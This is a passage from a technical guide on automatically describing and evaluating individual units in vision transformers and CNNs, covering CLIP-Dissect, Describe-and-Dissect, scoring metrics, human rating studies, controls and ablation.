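$$\mathrm{score}_k(t_m) = \log S_k(t_m) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} S_j(t_m)\Big)$$

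The first line is the probability CLIP would give the word if it had to choose one word from the list for that image. The constant $a = 10$ sets how strongly this probability favors the best match. The membership $r_k(x_i)$ is the degree to which an image counts as an exemplar of the unit. It is 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. An image with membership 0 contributes a factor of 1, which has no effect, and one with membership 1 would contribute the word's probability. $S_k$ therefore estimates the probability that the word fits all the exemplars. The last term subtracts the log of this estimate's average over the set $C$ of units in the layer, with $\lambda = 1$.

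An example with three images, two words and two units shows why the last term is included. Each unit has two exemplars, with memberships 0.998 and 0.97.

| Image | Similarity to "stripes" | Similarity to "outdoors" | $p$(stripes) | $p$(outdoors) | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on a plain | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5 | 1 |
| Striped tent | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4 | 0 |
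| Lawn | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 6 |

For unit A and "stripes", the zebra contributes 1 + 0.998 · (0.45 − 1) = 0.45 and the tent 1 + 0.97 · (0.48 − 1) = 0.49. Their product is 0.22. The other products follow in the same way.

| Quantity | "stripes" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ for unit A | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| $S$ for unit B | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Average over both units | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Score for unit A | **0.47** | −0.29 |
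| Score for unit B | −0.90 | **0.22** |

Without the last term, unit A would get the label "outdoors", because both of its exemplars are outdoor pictures. The term changes A's label to "stripes", because "outdoors" fits unit B even better.

With 20,000 words, each probability is tiny, and the score becomes easier to interpret. If an image's similarity to a word is 0.1 above its average over the list, the word's probability is about $e/20{,}000$, or 0.00014. For values this small,

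$$\log(1 - r + rp) \approx \log(1 - r) + \frac{r}{1-r}\,p$$

so the score is roughly a weighted sum of the word's probabilities on the exemplars, minus the average of the same sum over the layer's units. The weight is 499 for the first image and 32 for the hundredth, and the first ten images carry about a third of the total. A handful of odd images at the top, such as those whose maximum falls on a high-norm token, can thus decide the label.

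The score therefore also depends on the length of the word list. Dropping half of the words at random roughly doubles each remaining word's probability, and so its score. Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a unit as interpretable if its score exceeds 0.16, a cutoff they derived from ratings of units in two ResNets. That cutoff doesn't apply to a different word list. A high score also doesn't mean that a label is accurate in any absolute sense. If every unit in a layer had the same exemplars, every word would score 0, even one that described the pictures well.

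For 500 randomly chosen units in those ResNets, two raters compared each label with the unit's ten top images. The average rating was 0.655, where 1 means that the label fits most of the images, and layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.815. Oikarinen and Weng also looked at less strongly activating images for the units with the best scores. The labels still fitted the top 0.1% of images, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related. (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* examines how much of a unit's effect comes from such weaker activations.) For ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and Weng show only the units with the highest scores at the encoder's output, read at CLS, and give no ratings. These examples show that the method can find sensible labels there, but not how often it does.

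CLIP-Dissect can also name things that are missing from the probing set. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs without dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units in ResNet-50's output layer. A label may therefore name something that none of the exemplars show. If a unit is labeled "heron" but its exemplars all show dolphins, an analyst can't tell from the score whether the label is a good inference or a mistake.

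### Writing a description

A single word can't express "red objects on a white background". MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) writes longer descriptions. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), it was trained on crowdsourced descriptions of 20,000 units, and it describes a new unit from the active regions of the 15 images that activate it most. MILAN chooses the description by weighted pointwise mutual information, using one trained model to estimate how well a description fits the regions and another to estimate how common the description is in general.

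A trained describer tends to do worse on networks unlike those in its training data. In a comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, a version of MILAN trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus unit in a scene classifier "vehicles". Before using MILAN on a transformer, an analyst should therefore check which transformer units the annotators described, which layers those units came from, and how the researchers selected them. Training on descriptions of hidden MLP units, for example, would prepare MILAN poorly for describing residual-stream channels.

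The human annotations are also a poor benchmark. Bai and colleagues found that describing every unit as "depictions" matched the annotations better than any method they compared. They suspect that annotators disagreed so much that a vague word was the safest guess.

Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, trains nothing and chains together existing models:

1. Take the activation maps of the top images, choose a threshold that best separates high values from low ones, and cut out the largest active regions. Add these crops to the probing set.
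2. Record the unit on the crops too, and keep the images and crops with the highest mean activation.
3. Caption each of them with BLIP, an image-captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, shortens the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them share.
4. Generate ten images for each description with Stable Diffusion, run all 50 through the network, and rank them by the unit's activation.
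5. Choose the description whose images rank highest, taking into account how closely they resemble the original exemplars.

In step 5, each description gets the average of the squared ranks of its five best images. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 give 20.6, and ranks of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 give 56.4, so the first description is ahead. The best of the five descriptions receives a factor of 4, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The final score is this factor times the average CLIP similarity between synthetic images and exemplars. The second description overtakes the first if its similarity is more than a third higher, even though its images excite the unit less.

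Bai and colleagues generate new images to distinguish what a unit detects from what merely appears alongside it in the probing set. This works only if the new images show one without the other. If a unit responds to water and its exemplars show boats, "boat" will be one of the candidate descriptions, but a generator asked for boats will usually draw them on water. Asking for boats on trailers would be a better test. On 200 units of ResNet-50, using generated images to select among the candidates raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

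The method as a whole did clearly better than its predecessors in a crowdsourced comparison on the same network. Raters gave its descriptions an average score of 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN, and chose them as the best of four in 51% of cases. The raters saw the images with the highest mean activation, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

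For transformers, the evidence is again a figure. It shows randomly selected units at the encoder output of ViT-B/16, which is fairer than showing the best ones, but Bai and colleagues themselves judged the descriptions to be good overall and better than those of CLIP-Dissect.

The cropping step, which uses a unit's activation map, also needs care on a transformer. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the maps of individual channels are nearly uniform, so there may be no meaningful region to crop. In earlier blocks, the active region may be a single patch. Enlarging a 16-pixel patch to the 224 pixels the model expects magnifies it 14 times, so a fine texture that activated the unit blurs into a few blobs. It is safer to show such a crop to the captioner without measuring the unit's activation on it again.

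An agent such as MAIA could do more than these fixed pipelines. For example, it could move a corner a few pixels across a patch border and test whether a transformer unit's response disappears. A captioner given only the top exemplars cannot discover this dependence on the patch border.

### From colours to objects

The most extensive use of automatic labels on vision transformers is *From Colors to Classes*, a layer-by-layer study by Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025). They applied CLIP-Dissect to the MLP outputs in all 12 blocks of four models, with 768 channels per block. They used the usual list of 20,000 words and a probing set that combined the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 63,305 images from Broden. In each layer, they kept only the channels that scored above the layer's mean.

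| Model | Training signal | Mean score, averaged over layers | Channels kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | class labels | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 317 ± 13 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 323 ± 11 |
| CLIP | image captions | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 309 ± 13 |
| MAE | reconstructing masked images | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 331 ± 17 |

Colours were the largest category of labels in the first layer of every model and almost absent from the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, and made up almost half of the labels in the middle of MAE. Objects and living things dominated the late layers. The number of different labels was below 100 in early layers and roughly twice as high in late ones, although in DINOv2 it first fell slightly and then jumped in the last layer. ResNet50 had a similar progression from colours to objects.

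It is unclear how much of this is a property of the models. The study used CLIP-Dissect's original code, with minor changes to support models from Hugging Face, a library of pre-trained networks. The original code keeps only the CLS token of a transformer layer. Unless the study changed this, all these labels describe the MLPs' output at the CLS token, not activity at the patches.

Colours could be prominent in the first layer because averaging patches tends to preserve colour and cancel edges. CLS starts out the same for every image, and the first attention layer can only give it weighted averages of the patches. The patch embedding is a linear map, so apart from position embeddings and layer normalisation, averaging the patch tokens is equivalent to embedding the average patch. A patch that is dark on the left and another that is dark on the right average to plain grey, whereas patches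 of green lawn average to green. Edges cancel less completely when attention concentrates on a few patches, but one would still expect to find mainly colour at CLS this early.

Patch tokens in early layers carry more than that. Ghiasi and colleagues' images for early hidden MLP units showed edges and textures, and researchers training sparse autoencoders found a corner detector in the first layer. The agreement with ResNet50 is not conclusive either, because CLIP-Dissect by default averages a convolutional channel over all positions, which also favours properties of the whole image.

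Dorszewski and colleagues argue that early layers have fewer distinct labels because many channels encode the same concept, not because the labels are less reliable. Their evidence is that they keep a similar number of channels in every layer. But a cutoff at the mean keeps a similar share of channels almost regardless of label quality. If every score in a layer fell by half, the same channels would pass. The mean scores are better evidence. They hardly vary between layers in the supervised model, which supports the claim, but they vary more in DINOv2 and CLIP.

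Some of the repetition may arise because English has fewer words for colours than for objects. Of the 1,450 words that remained as labels across all the models, 45 named colours and 449 named objects or machines. A layer with 300 colour-selective channels therefore could not have 300 different colour labels, even if each channel preferred a different shade or arrangement. "Green" appeared 19 times in the first layer of the supervised model, and those channels may well differ in ways the list has no words for.

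Several other results support the general trend from simple to complex. Dorszewski and colleagues used a separate model to predict how complex people would find each channel's five top images. Predicted complexity rose with depth in three of the four models, while in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end. This measure doesn't depend on the labels, though it uses the same activations. According to Dorszewski and colleagues, *Beyond Scalars* (2024), which looks for concepts without labelling single channels, also found mainly colours and structures in early layers and more numerous, object-like concepts in the last layer. These results and Ghiasi and colleagues' images make the overall trend credible, but the claims that colours come first and that the number of concepts doubles are less secure.

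Relabelling the hidden MLP units by their maximum activation over patches would show how much the result depends on reading the CLS token. The random-rotation control would show whether the progression is a property of individual channels or only of each layer as a whole.

Dorszewski and colleagues also labelled models after further training on bird species or blood cells. The number of different labels fell, mainly in late layers, and the categories shifted. After training on blood cells, labels for colours and textures became more common, and labels for objects and living things became less common. The probing set still consisted of ordinary photographs and textures, so it would have had no suitable examples for a channel that had become selective for a type of blood cell. The apparent loss of concepts could therefore partly reflect new concepts that the probing set doesn't cover.

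### Where labels go wrong

CLIP scores the whole image even when a transformer unit responds to a single patch. If the exemplars of a unit that detects window corners include streets, kitchens and trains, no scene word fits them all, and the analyst can at least tell from the low score that the label is poor. The result is more misleading when most window frames in the probing set appear in street scenes, because the unit then gets the label "street" with a high score, and a check of the top images would seem to confirm it.

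Scoring crops around each unit's strongest patch avoids much of this problem. The formula stays the same, except that each row of $P$ now belongs to a crop. Encoding a crop for every patch of 113,305 images would mean 22 million crops, but softWPMI uses only 100 exemplars per unit, so the 3,072 hidden units of one block need at most 307,200. A crop of three by three patches gives CLIP some context and keeps the strongest patch in the centre. In deep layers, the full image is still worth using alongside the crop.

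Another problem arises when the labeller and the network being explained learned from the same data. In Dorszewski and colleagues' study, CLIP supplied the labels and was also one of the four models explained. The shared training didn't visibly inflate CLIP's average score, which was the same as the supervised model's, but a shared mistake needn't raise the average. If both models treat the printed word "pizza" like a picture of a pizza, a unit that responds to the writing gets the label "pizza", and the score doesn't reveal the error. Switching to Describe-and-Dissect removes only part of the dependence, because it also uses CLIP to compare images. Labelling a sample of units with a model trained on different data and examining the disagreements would check for shared mistakes with little effort. The labels are also limited by what CLIP knows, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method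 may not work without adaptation on networks for specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images.

Word lists made from common English also describe units in early layers poorly. In the first layers of two ResNets, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably detected blue, and "snorkeling" to several blue or green units. Human annotators made the "underwater" mistake too. A count by category would treat "snorkeling" as an activity and "zebra" as an animal, although the units respond to colour and stripes. Such errors make early layers look more advanced than they are, so they would weaken the trend that Dorszewski and colleagues found and can't have produced it.

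Adding phrases such as "diagonal stripes" or "white background" to the list helps only if CLIP can recognise what they describe. One can test this first on drawn patterns. For units in early layers, it may be more reliable to show the network gratings, corners and uniform colours and record which ones raise a unit's activation.

Finally, most labelling methods return a label even when there is nothing to describe. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, and 41.65% of the units in its last block were labelled "fishing". Removing all of them left the accuracy for each of the ten classes unchanged to two decimal places. They concluded that the units were irrelevant to the task. The most likely reason is that the units were never active. When a unit's activation is zero for every image, the ranking of images is arbitrary, and all such units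 can end up with the same top images and the same label. The GELU rarely produces exact ties, but a transformer unit whose activation hardly varies between images has the same problem. Leaving out units with almost no variation over the probing set, and inspecting any label that recurs unusually often, will catch most of these cases.

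## Checking whether a description is right

It makes sense to test a description first on held-out images, which were not used to produce it, and then with generated images, predictions of the unit's full range of activations, and human raters. Random units and shuffled labels show what score a worthless description would get.

### Held-out images

Let $a_i$ be the unit's pooled activation on held-out image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. Dataset labels, a model such as CLIP, or human raters can supply $c_i$. Some scores also need a binary value for the unit's activation, so the analyst counts the unit as active on a fixed share of images.

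Suppose the ten images that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, and the unit is labeled "dog". The analyst takes 10,000 held-out images and counts the unit as active on the 2% that activate it most strongly.

| | Shows a dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Unit inactive | 1,140 | 8,660 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of active images that fit the description, here 60/200 = 0.30. *Precision* is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit, here 60/1,200 = 0.05. Most images of dogs don't activate the unit, and most images that do activate it show something else, such as sheep, rugs and woollen hats.

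"Curly white fur" would also have fitted all ten top images. If it fits 250 of the held-out images and the unit is active on 160 of those, recall is 0.80 and precision is 0.64. The top ten images alone would not have shown that this description predicts the unit fairly well and the other hardly at all.

Papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the activation, as in the example. Papers that treat the unit as a classifier for the concept swap the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that asking raters whether a label fits the top images measures only recall, so "animal" would pass for any unit that responds to dogs.

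### Choosing a score

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on units with a known correct concept by corrupting the concept's labels. In the first, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the second, they added as many false positive labels as there were true ones, which imitates a description that is too general. A useful score should fall in both checks. The table gives the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

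TP is the number of images that fit the description and activate the unit, FP is the number that fit the description but don't activate the unit, and FN is the number that activate the unit but don't fit the description.

| Score | Formula | Labels deleted | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
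| Accuracy | share of all images predicted correctly | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUC | chance that an active image has a higher $c$ than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | chance that a fitting image has a higher $a$ than another image | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
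| Correlation | see below | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Of 18 scores, only these four and cosine similarity passed. To pass, a score had to exceed 90% in both checks, on real units and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

Most failures occur because the unit is active on few images. Suppose a unit is active on one image in 1,000 and a label matches it exactly. If we then add enough false positive labels to double the number of positives, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, but AUC only drops to 0.9995, because almost all of the inactive images are still labeled correctly. Accuracy has the same weakness. In the example above, "dog" has an accuracy of 87.2%, while a description that fits no image would have an accuracy of 98%.

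The correlation uses the activations without a threshold:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the means and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations. Correlation also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect labels on units whose concept was already known.

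Cosine similarity did almost as well, but it is a poor choice for residual-stream channels because, unlike correlation, it changes when a constant is added to every value. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 on four images, the correct label (0, 0, 0, 1) gets a cosine of 1. If the channel also has a constant offset of 10, as an outlier channel might, the correct label gets 0.54, while a label that fits every image gets 0.999.

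The published percentages average over vision and language models, so they don't describe vision transformers separately. But the simulated units don't use a network, and rare activation causes the same problem in any architecture.

How the analyst samples the images also matters. Correlation failed the check with added labels when half of the sample came from the 0.2% of images that activated the unit most and the other half was random. Oversampling images with high activations saves money, but the analyst then has to weight the images to correct for it.

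### Images generated from the description

Held-out images may contain few examples of what a description names. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate the examples instead:

1. Use the description as a prompt for a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL in most of their experiments, and generate a set of images.
2. Record the unit on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation images.
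3. Compare the control activations $A_0$ with the synthetic ones $A_1$.

They use two scores. AUC is the share of pairs in which the synthetic image activates the unit more than the control image does. MAD is the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of the controls:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0||A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf 1[a<b] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar A_1-\bar A_0}{\mathrm{sd}(A_0)}$$

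With control values 0, 1, 2 and 5 and synthetic values 3 and 4, the synthetic value is higher in six of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.75. MAD is (3.5 − 2)/2.16, or 0.69.

Kopf and colleagues scored labels for 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each model, including two vision transformers. The INVERT method chooses the concept from a dataset's labels that a unit's activation separates best from everything else.

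| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

These are average AUC values, where 0.5 is chance. INVERT optimises AUC when it picks a label, which Kopf and colleagues note may favour it. MILAN's scores may also be low because it produces descriptions such as "white areas" that an image generator can't draw reliably. The pooling formula Kopf and colleagues give averages over the height and width of a map, so anyone repeating the ViT rows has to check the code to see which tokens were averaged.

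CoSy's AUC is the inverse AUC in the table of scores, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. Suppose a unit has the same high value on every image of a dog and zero elsewhere, and 12% of the control images show dogs. Generated images of dogs score higher than 88% of the controls, and so do generated images of poodles. Both labels get 0.88, though most of the dogs that activate the unit aren't poodles. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining them into F1. *LINE*, from 2026, still uses CoSy to compare labels, so its scores don't penalize narrow labels either.

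Kopf and colleagues found that close-up prompts work well for object datasets. With transformers, however, a close-up puts the object on most of the patches, so mean pooling gives a high value even if the unit barely responds to the object at its usual size. Recording the maximum over patches as well would reveal part of this problem.

### The output layer as a trial run

Each unit in a classifier's output layer has a known correct label, the class name, which makes these units convenient for checking the scoring procedure itself. On 50 output units of ViT-B/16, Kopf and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.99 for the class names and 0.49 for random ones, so the procedure evidently works there. The best labels for ViT-B/16's hidden layer averaged only 0.89, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from bad labels and how much from units that have no good label.

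An output unit is unusually easy to describe. Training pushes it towards one named category, usually a concrete noun that CLIP can recognise and an image generator can draw. It also has a single value per image, so testing on it can't detect a mistake in the choice of tokens or pooling. A hidden MLP unit has 197 values per image and no target label, and it may respond to several unrelated things or to an edge at one position on the patch grid. If a method fails on output units, it has a fault worth fixing before trying hidden units, but success is only weak evidence that it will work on them. The same reservation applies to the part of Oikarinen and colleagues' evaluation that uses units with known concepts.

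### Predicting the whole range of activations

Exemplars come from the extreme end of a unit's activations. To find out how much of the unit's work happens there, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on every ImageNet validation image. The impact $I_i$ on image $i$ combines the changes in accuracy and loss. *Top Impact* is the share of the total that falls on the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activation:

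$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |I_i|}$$

| Images with the highest activation | Share of total impact |
|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%), as MILAN uses | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%), as CLIP-Dissect uses | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 has about seven times the impact of an average one, but together those images make up very little of the total impact. The total may exaggerate the role of low activations because it sums absolute values, so tiny and possibly meaningless changes on tens of thousands of images add up instead of canceling. Even so, the top images' share is so small that a description of them alone can't account for most of what the channel does. The measurement covers only a CNN, but repeating it for the hidden units of a ViT would be straightforward.

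Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j\,P(c_j \mid x)$$

$P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c_j$. It comes from either dataset labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that judges each concept separately, so several can be present at once. A regression with a penalty on the number of concepts first finds promising candidates. A greedy search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, until adding another no longer helps enough. Both steps fit the whole range of activations, not just the highest ones.

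One channel in ResNet-50 activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Its explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For an image with probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.2 for these concepts, the three terms would add 2.90 to the predicted activation.

They test an explanation by *simulation*, which means predicting the unit's activations on the 20% of images kept for testing and correlating the predictions with the real values. The probabilities for the test come from a different SigLIP model than the one used in writing the explanation. This reduces the risk that an explanation scores well because both models make the same mistake, although two models from the same family could still share some mistakes.

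The method extends to transformers. For an MLP layer of ViT-B/16, the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports average correlations of 0.32 using concepts from dataset labels and 0.35 using concepts from SigLIP. The corresponding figures for the last stage of ResNet-50 are 0.29 and 0.38. INVERT, allowed to combine three concepts with logical operators, reached 0.11 on ViT-B/16 and 0.23 on ResNet-50. The method's code repository, *Linear Explanations* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), lists 0.19 and 0.22 for the larger ViT-L/32.

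The best automatic descriptions tested on ViT units so far have a correlation of 0.35, which means that they account for about 12% of the variance in a unit's activation.

### Human judgement

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can tell from example images what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range, then picked which of two new images activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, where chance is 0.5. The study covered nine models, including a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B, with 84 random units per model and 30 responses per unit.

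When the exemplars were real photographs, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for every model. ViT and ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, scored below the much older GoogLeNet, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that neither larger models nor larger datasets make single units easier to understand.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images also have activations near the extremes. Performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew those images from around the 99th percentile of activations. They ran this harder version only on two ResNets, so the corresponding figure for a ViT is unknown.

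They took their ViT units from the position-wise feedforward layers, based on Ghiasi and colleagues' work. For convolutional layers, they define a unit as one feature map, averaged over its positions. A replication on ViTs would also need to specify how a unit's activations across tokens become one value, and whether the unit is a channel in the MLP's wide hidden layer or in its output. They left out synthetic images for ViTs because, in their view, the large noise in Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure amounts to a random search for activating images, and removing it made the results unintelligible. This weakens the synthetic images as evidence about which layers to read.

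Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running this kind of experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with an automatic score, which makes screening every unit affordable. According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the human ranking of the nine models. Both studies rate how understandable a unit's exemplars are, but neither checks whether a particular description is true.

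*Beyond Top Activations* used human raters to check descriptions of 100 random units each in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. For each description, three raters judged each of 180 images, which cost about $2.20. The images were a weighted sample from the whole range of activations. The researchers turned the votes into a probability that the concept was present, using either the same starting probability for every image or SigLIP's estimate. The table shows the average correlation between this probability and the unit's activation.

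| Method | ResNet-50, votes only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, votes only | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Raters who saw only the top-activating images for ResNet-50 units clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions to CLIP-Dissect's. This advantage disappears over the whole range of activations, which is a good reason not to choose a method by ratings based on top-activating images.

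Linear Explanations' lead on the transformer is less certain than it appears in the last column. With votes only, its difference from CLIP-Dissect was not significant (p = 0.43). The scores in the last column also depend on the SigLIP model that Linear Explanations uses to find its concepts, which could inflate that method's score. However, MAIA's score rose by a similar factor, so less noisy labels probably explain much of the increase.

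People also disagree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each answer "yes" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the images by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The survey measures an explanation's usefulness as the rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus the rate without it. For a unit, that means asking some participants to choose between two images without seeing the description.

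Human raters may not be worth paying for on a small budget. In *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as raters who judged 800 images per unit.

### Random units and shuffled labels

To interpret a description's score, an analyst needs to know what a wrong description would score. The simplest control is to give each unit the description of another unit in the same layer and repeat the test. In CoSy's trial on ViT-B/16's output units, random class names averaged an AUC of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so individual wrong labels must often have scored 0.7 or more. If hidden units behave similarly, an AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence that a single label is right, even though an average of 0.75 over many units would be good.

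Shuffling the activations among the images tests whether a unit's score could be luck. If at most 5% of shuffles score as high as the real order, the label passes the usual threshold for significance. But if the labels for all 3,072 hidden units of one block were worthless, about 154 would still pass, so the analyst has to correct for the number of units.

The random-rotation control described earlier tests whether the model's own channels are better units than arbitrary mixtures of them, not whether a description is right. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows why such a baseline matters. In a language model, a new way of reading directions in the weights raised their interpretability scores, but it also raised the scores of random matrices. Most directions were no more interpretable than random ones, though a minority had very high scores.

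Robinson (2025) found that single channels at the layer outputs of vision transformers were surprisingly specialised, even though no nonlinearity singles out the axes there. This is some evidence that training favours those channels. The effect appeared in only some of the models tested, so the control is worth running on each model.

### Comparing a CNN with a vision transformer

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that the components of ViTs are usually less interpretable than those of the better CNNs, based on automatic measures checked against user studies. CoSy's results for CLIP-Dissect are consistent with this, with scores of 0.78 for ViT-B/16 and 0.95 for ResNet50. But in *Beyond Top Activations*, which used human votes, CLIP-Dissect scored almost equally on the two architectures.

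This disagreement may arise partly from where the studies read unit activations. CoSy read ResNet50 after a ReLU and spatial averaging, and ViT-B/16 at the layer that feeds the classification head, where no nonlinearity ties concepts to single channels. *Beyond Top Activations* read an MLP layer. The studies also used different scores, so the cause is uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. They sampled convolution and normalisation layers in CNNs, whose outputs can be large negative values, whereas a hidden ViT unit read after the GELU never falls below −0.17. Participants might therefore learn much less from the ViT unit's "least activating" images.

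The differences in pooling and map resolution described earlier can also create a gap by themselves. The number of units matters when a paper shows its best examples or counts its successes. If 1% of units have excellent labels, ViT-B/16 has about 369 such units in its hidden layers, and the last stage of ResNet-50 has about 20.

A fairer comparison would record activations from both networks after a nonlinearity at similar relative depths, pool over image positions with the same rule, reduce activation maps to a common grid, and sample the same number of units at random from each network. It would then compare how far each network's channels outperform their own rotated controls. The result would still apply only to those two trained models. Attributing it to the architecture would also require matching the training data and objective.

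### What a report must state

- The exact model and weights, the block and site, and whether the reading is before or after the nonlinearity.
- Which tokens belong to the unit, the pooling rule, and the treatment of CLS, registers and high-norm tokens.
- How many units the layer has, how the analyst chose those tested, and how many dropped out and why.
- The images used to write the descriptions and the separate images used to test them.
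- The labelling method, its word list or prompts, and any model that both wrote and judged the descriptions.
- The formula of each score, the threshold for counting a unit as active, and the source of the concept labels.
- The distribution of scores over all tested units, including the failures, next to the scores for shuffled descriptions and rotated channels.
- For human studies, what the raters saw, how many judged each item, and how well they agreed.

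## Measuring what a unit does to the output

A description can predict a unit's activations accurately even if the model's answers would be the same without the unit. Measuring a unit's effect requires intervening on the model or calculating how the unit's contribution reaches the output. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) shows how much response and effect can differ for whole tokens. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the patches whose features most resembled the CLS token lay mostly in the background. Masking those patches in the input image did not lower accuracy, even when the masking covered 70% of all patches.

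### Ablation and its scope

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with an uninformative value and records how the output changes. *Zero ablation* uses 0, and *mean ablation* uses the unit's average over a set of images. If a hidden MLP unit has activation $a_t$ at token $t$ and output row $w$ in $W_2$, replacing $a_t$ with $a'$ changes the residual stream at that token by

$$(a' - a_t)\,w$$

Suppose a unit stays between 2.8 and 3.2 on every image, with a mean of 3. Zero ablation subtracts about $3w$ each time, while mean ablation never changes the stream by more than $0.2w$. Zero ablation therefore removes a constant that the model may rely on, along with the information about the image. If a unit is 4 on one image in 100 and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.04, and the two methods have almost the same effect.

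A channel has a value at every token, so the analyst also has to choose where to replace it.

| Scope | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Does the model need this unit? | The result doesn't show where in the image the unit matters |
| CLS only | Does the unit matter in the model's summary of the image? | Later attention can still carry what the unit adds at the patches |
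| One patch | Does the response at this place matter? | Other patches may supply the same evidence |

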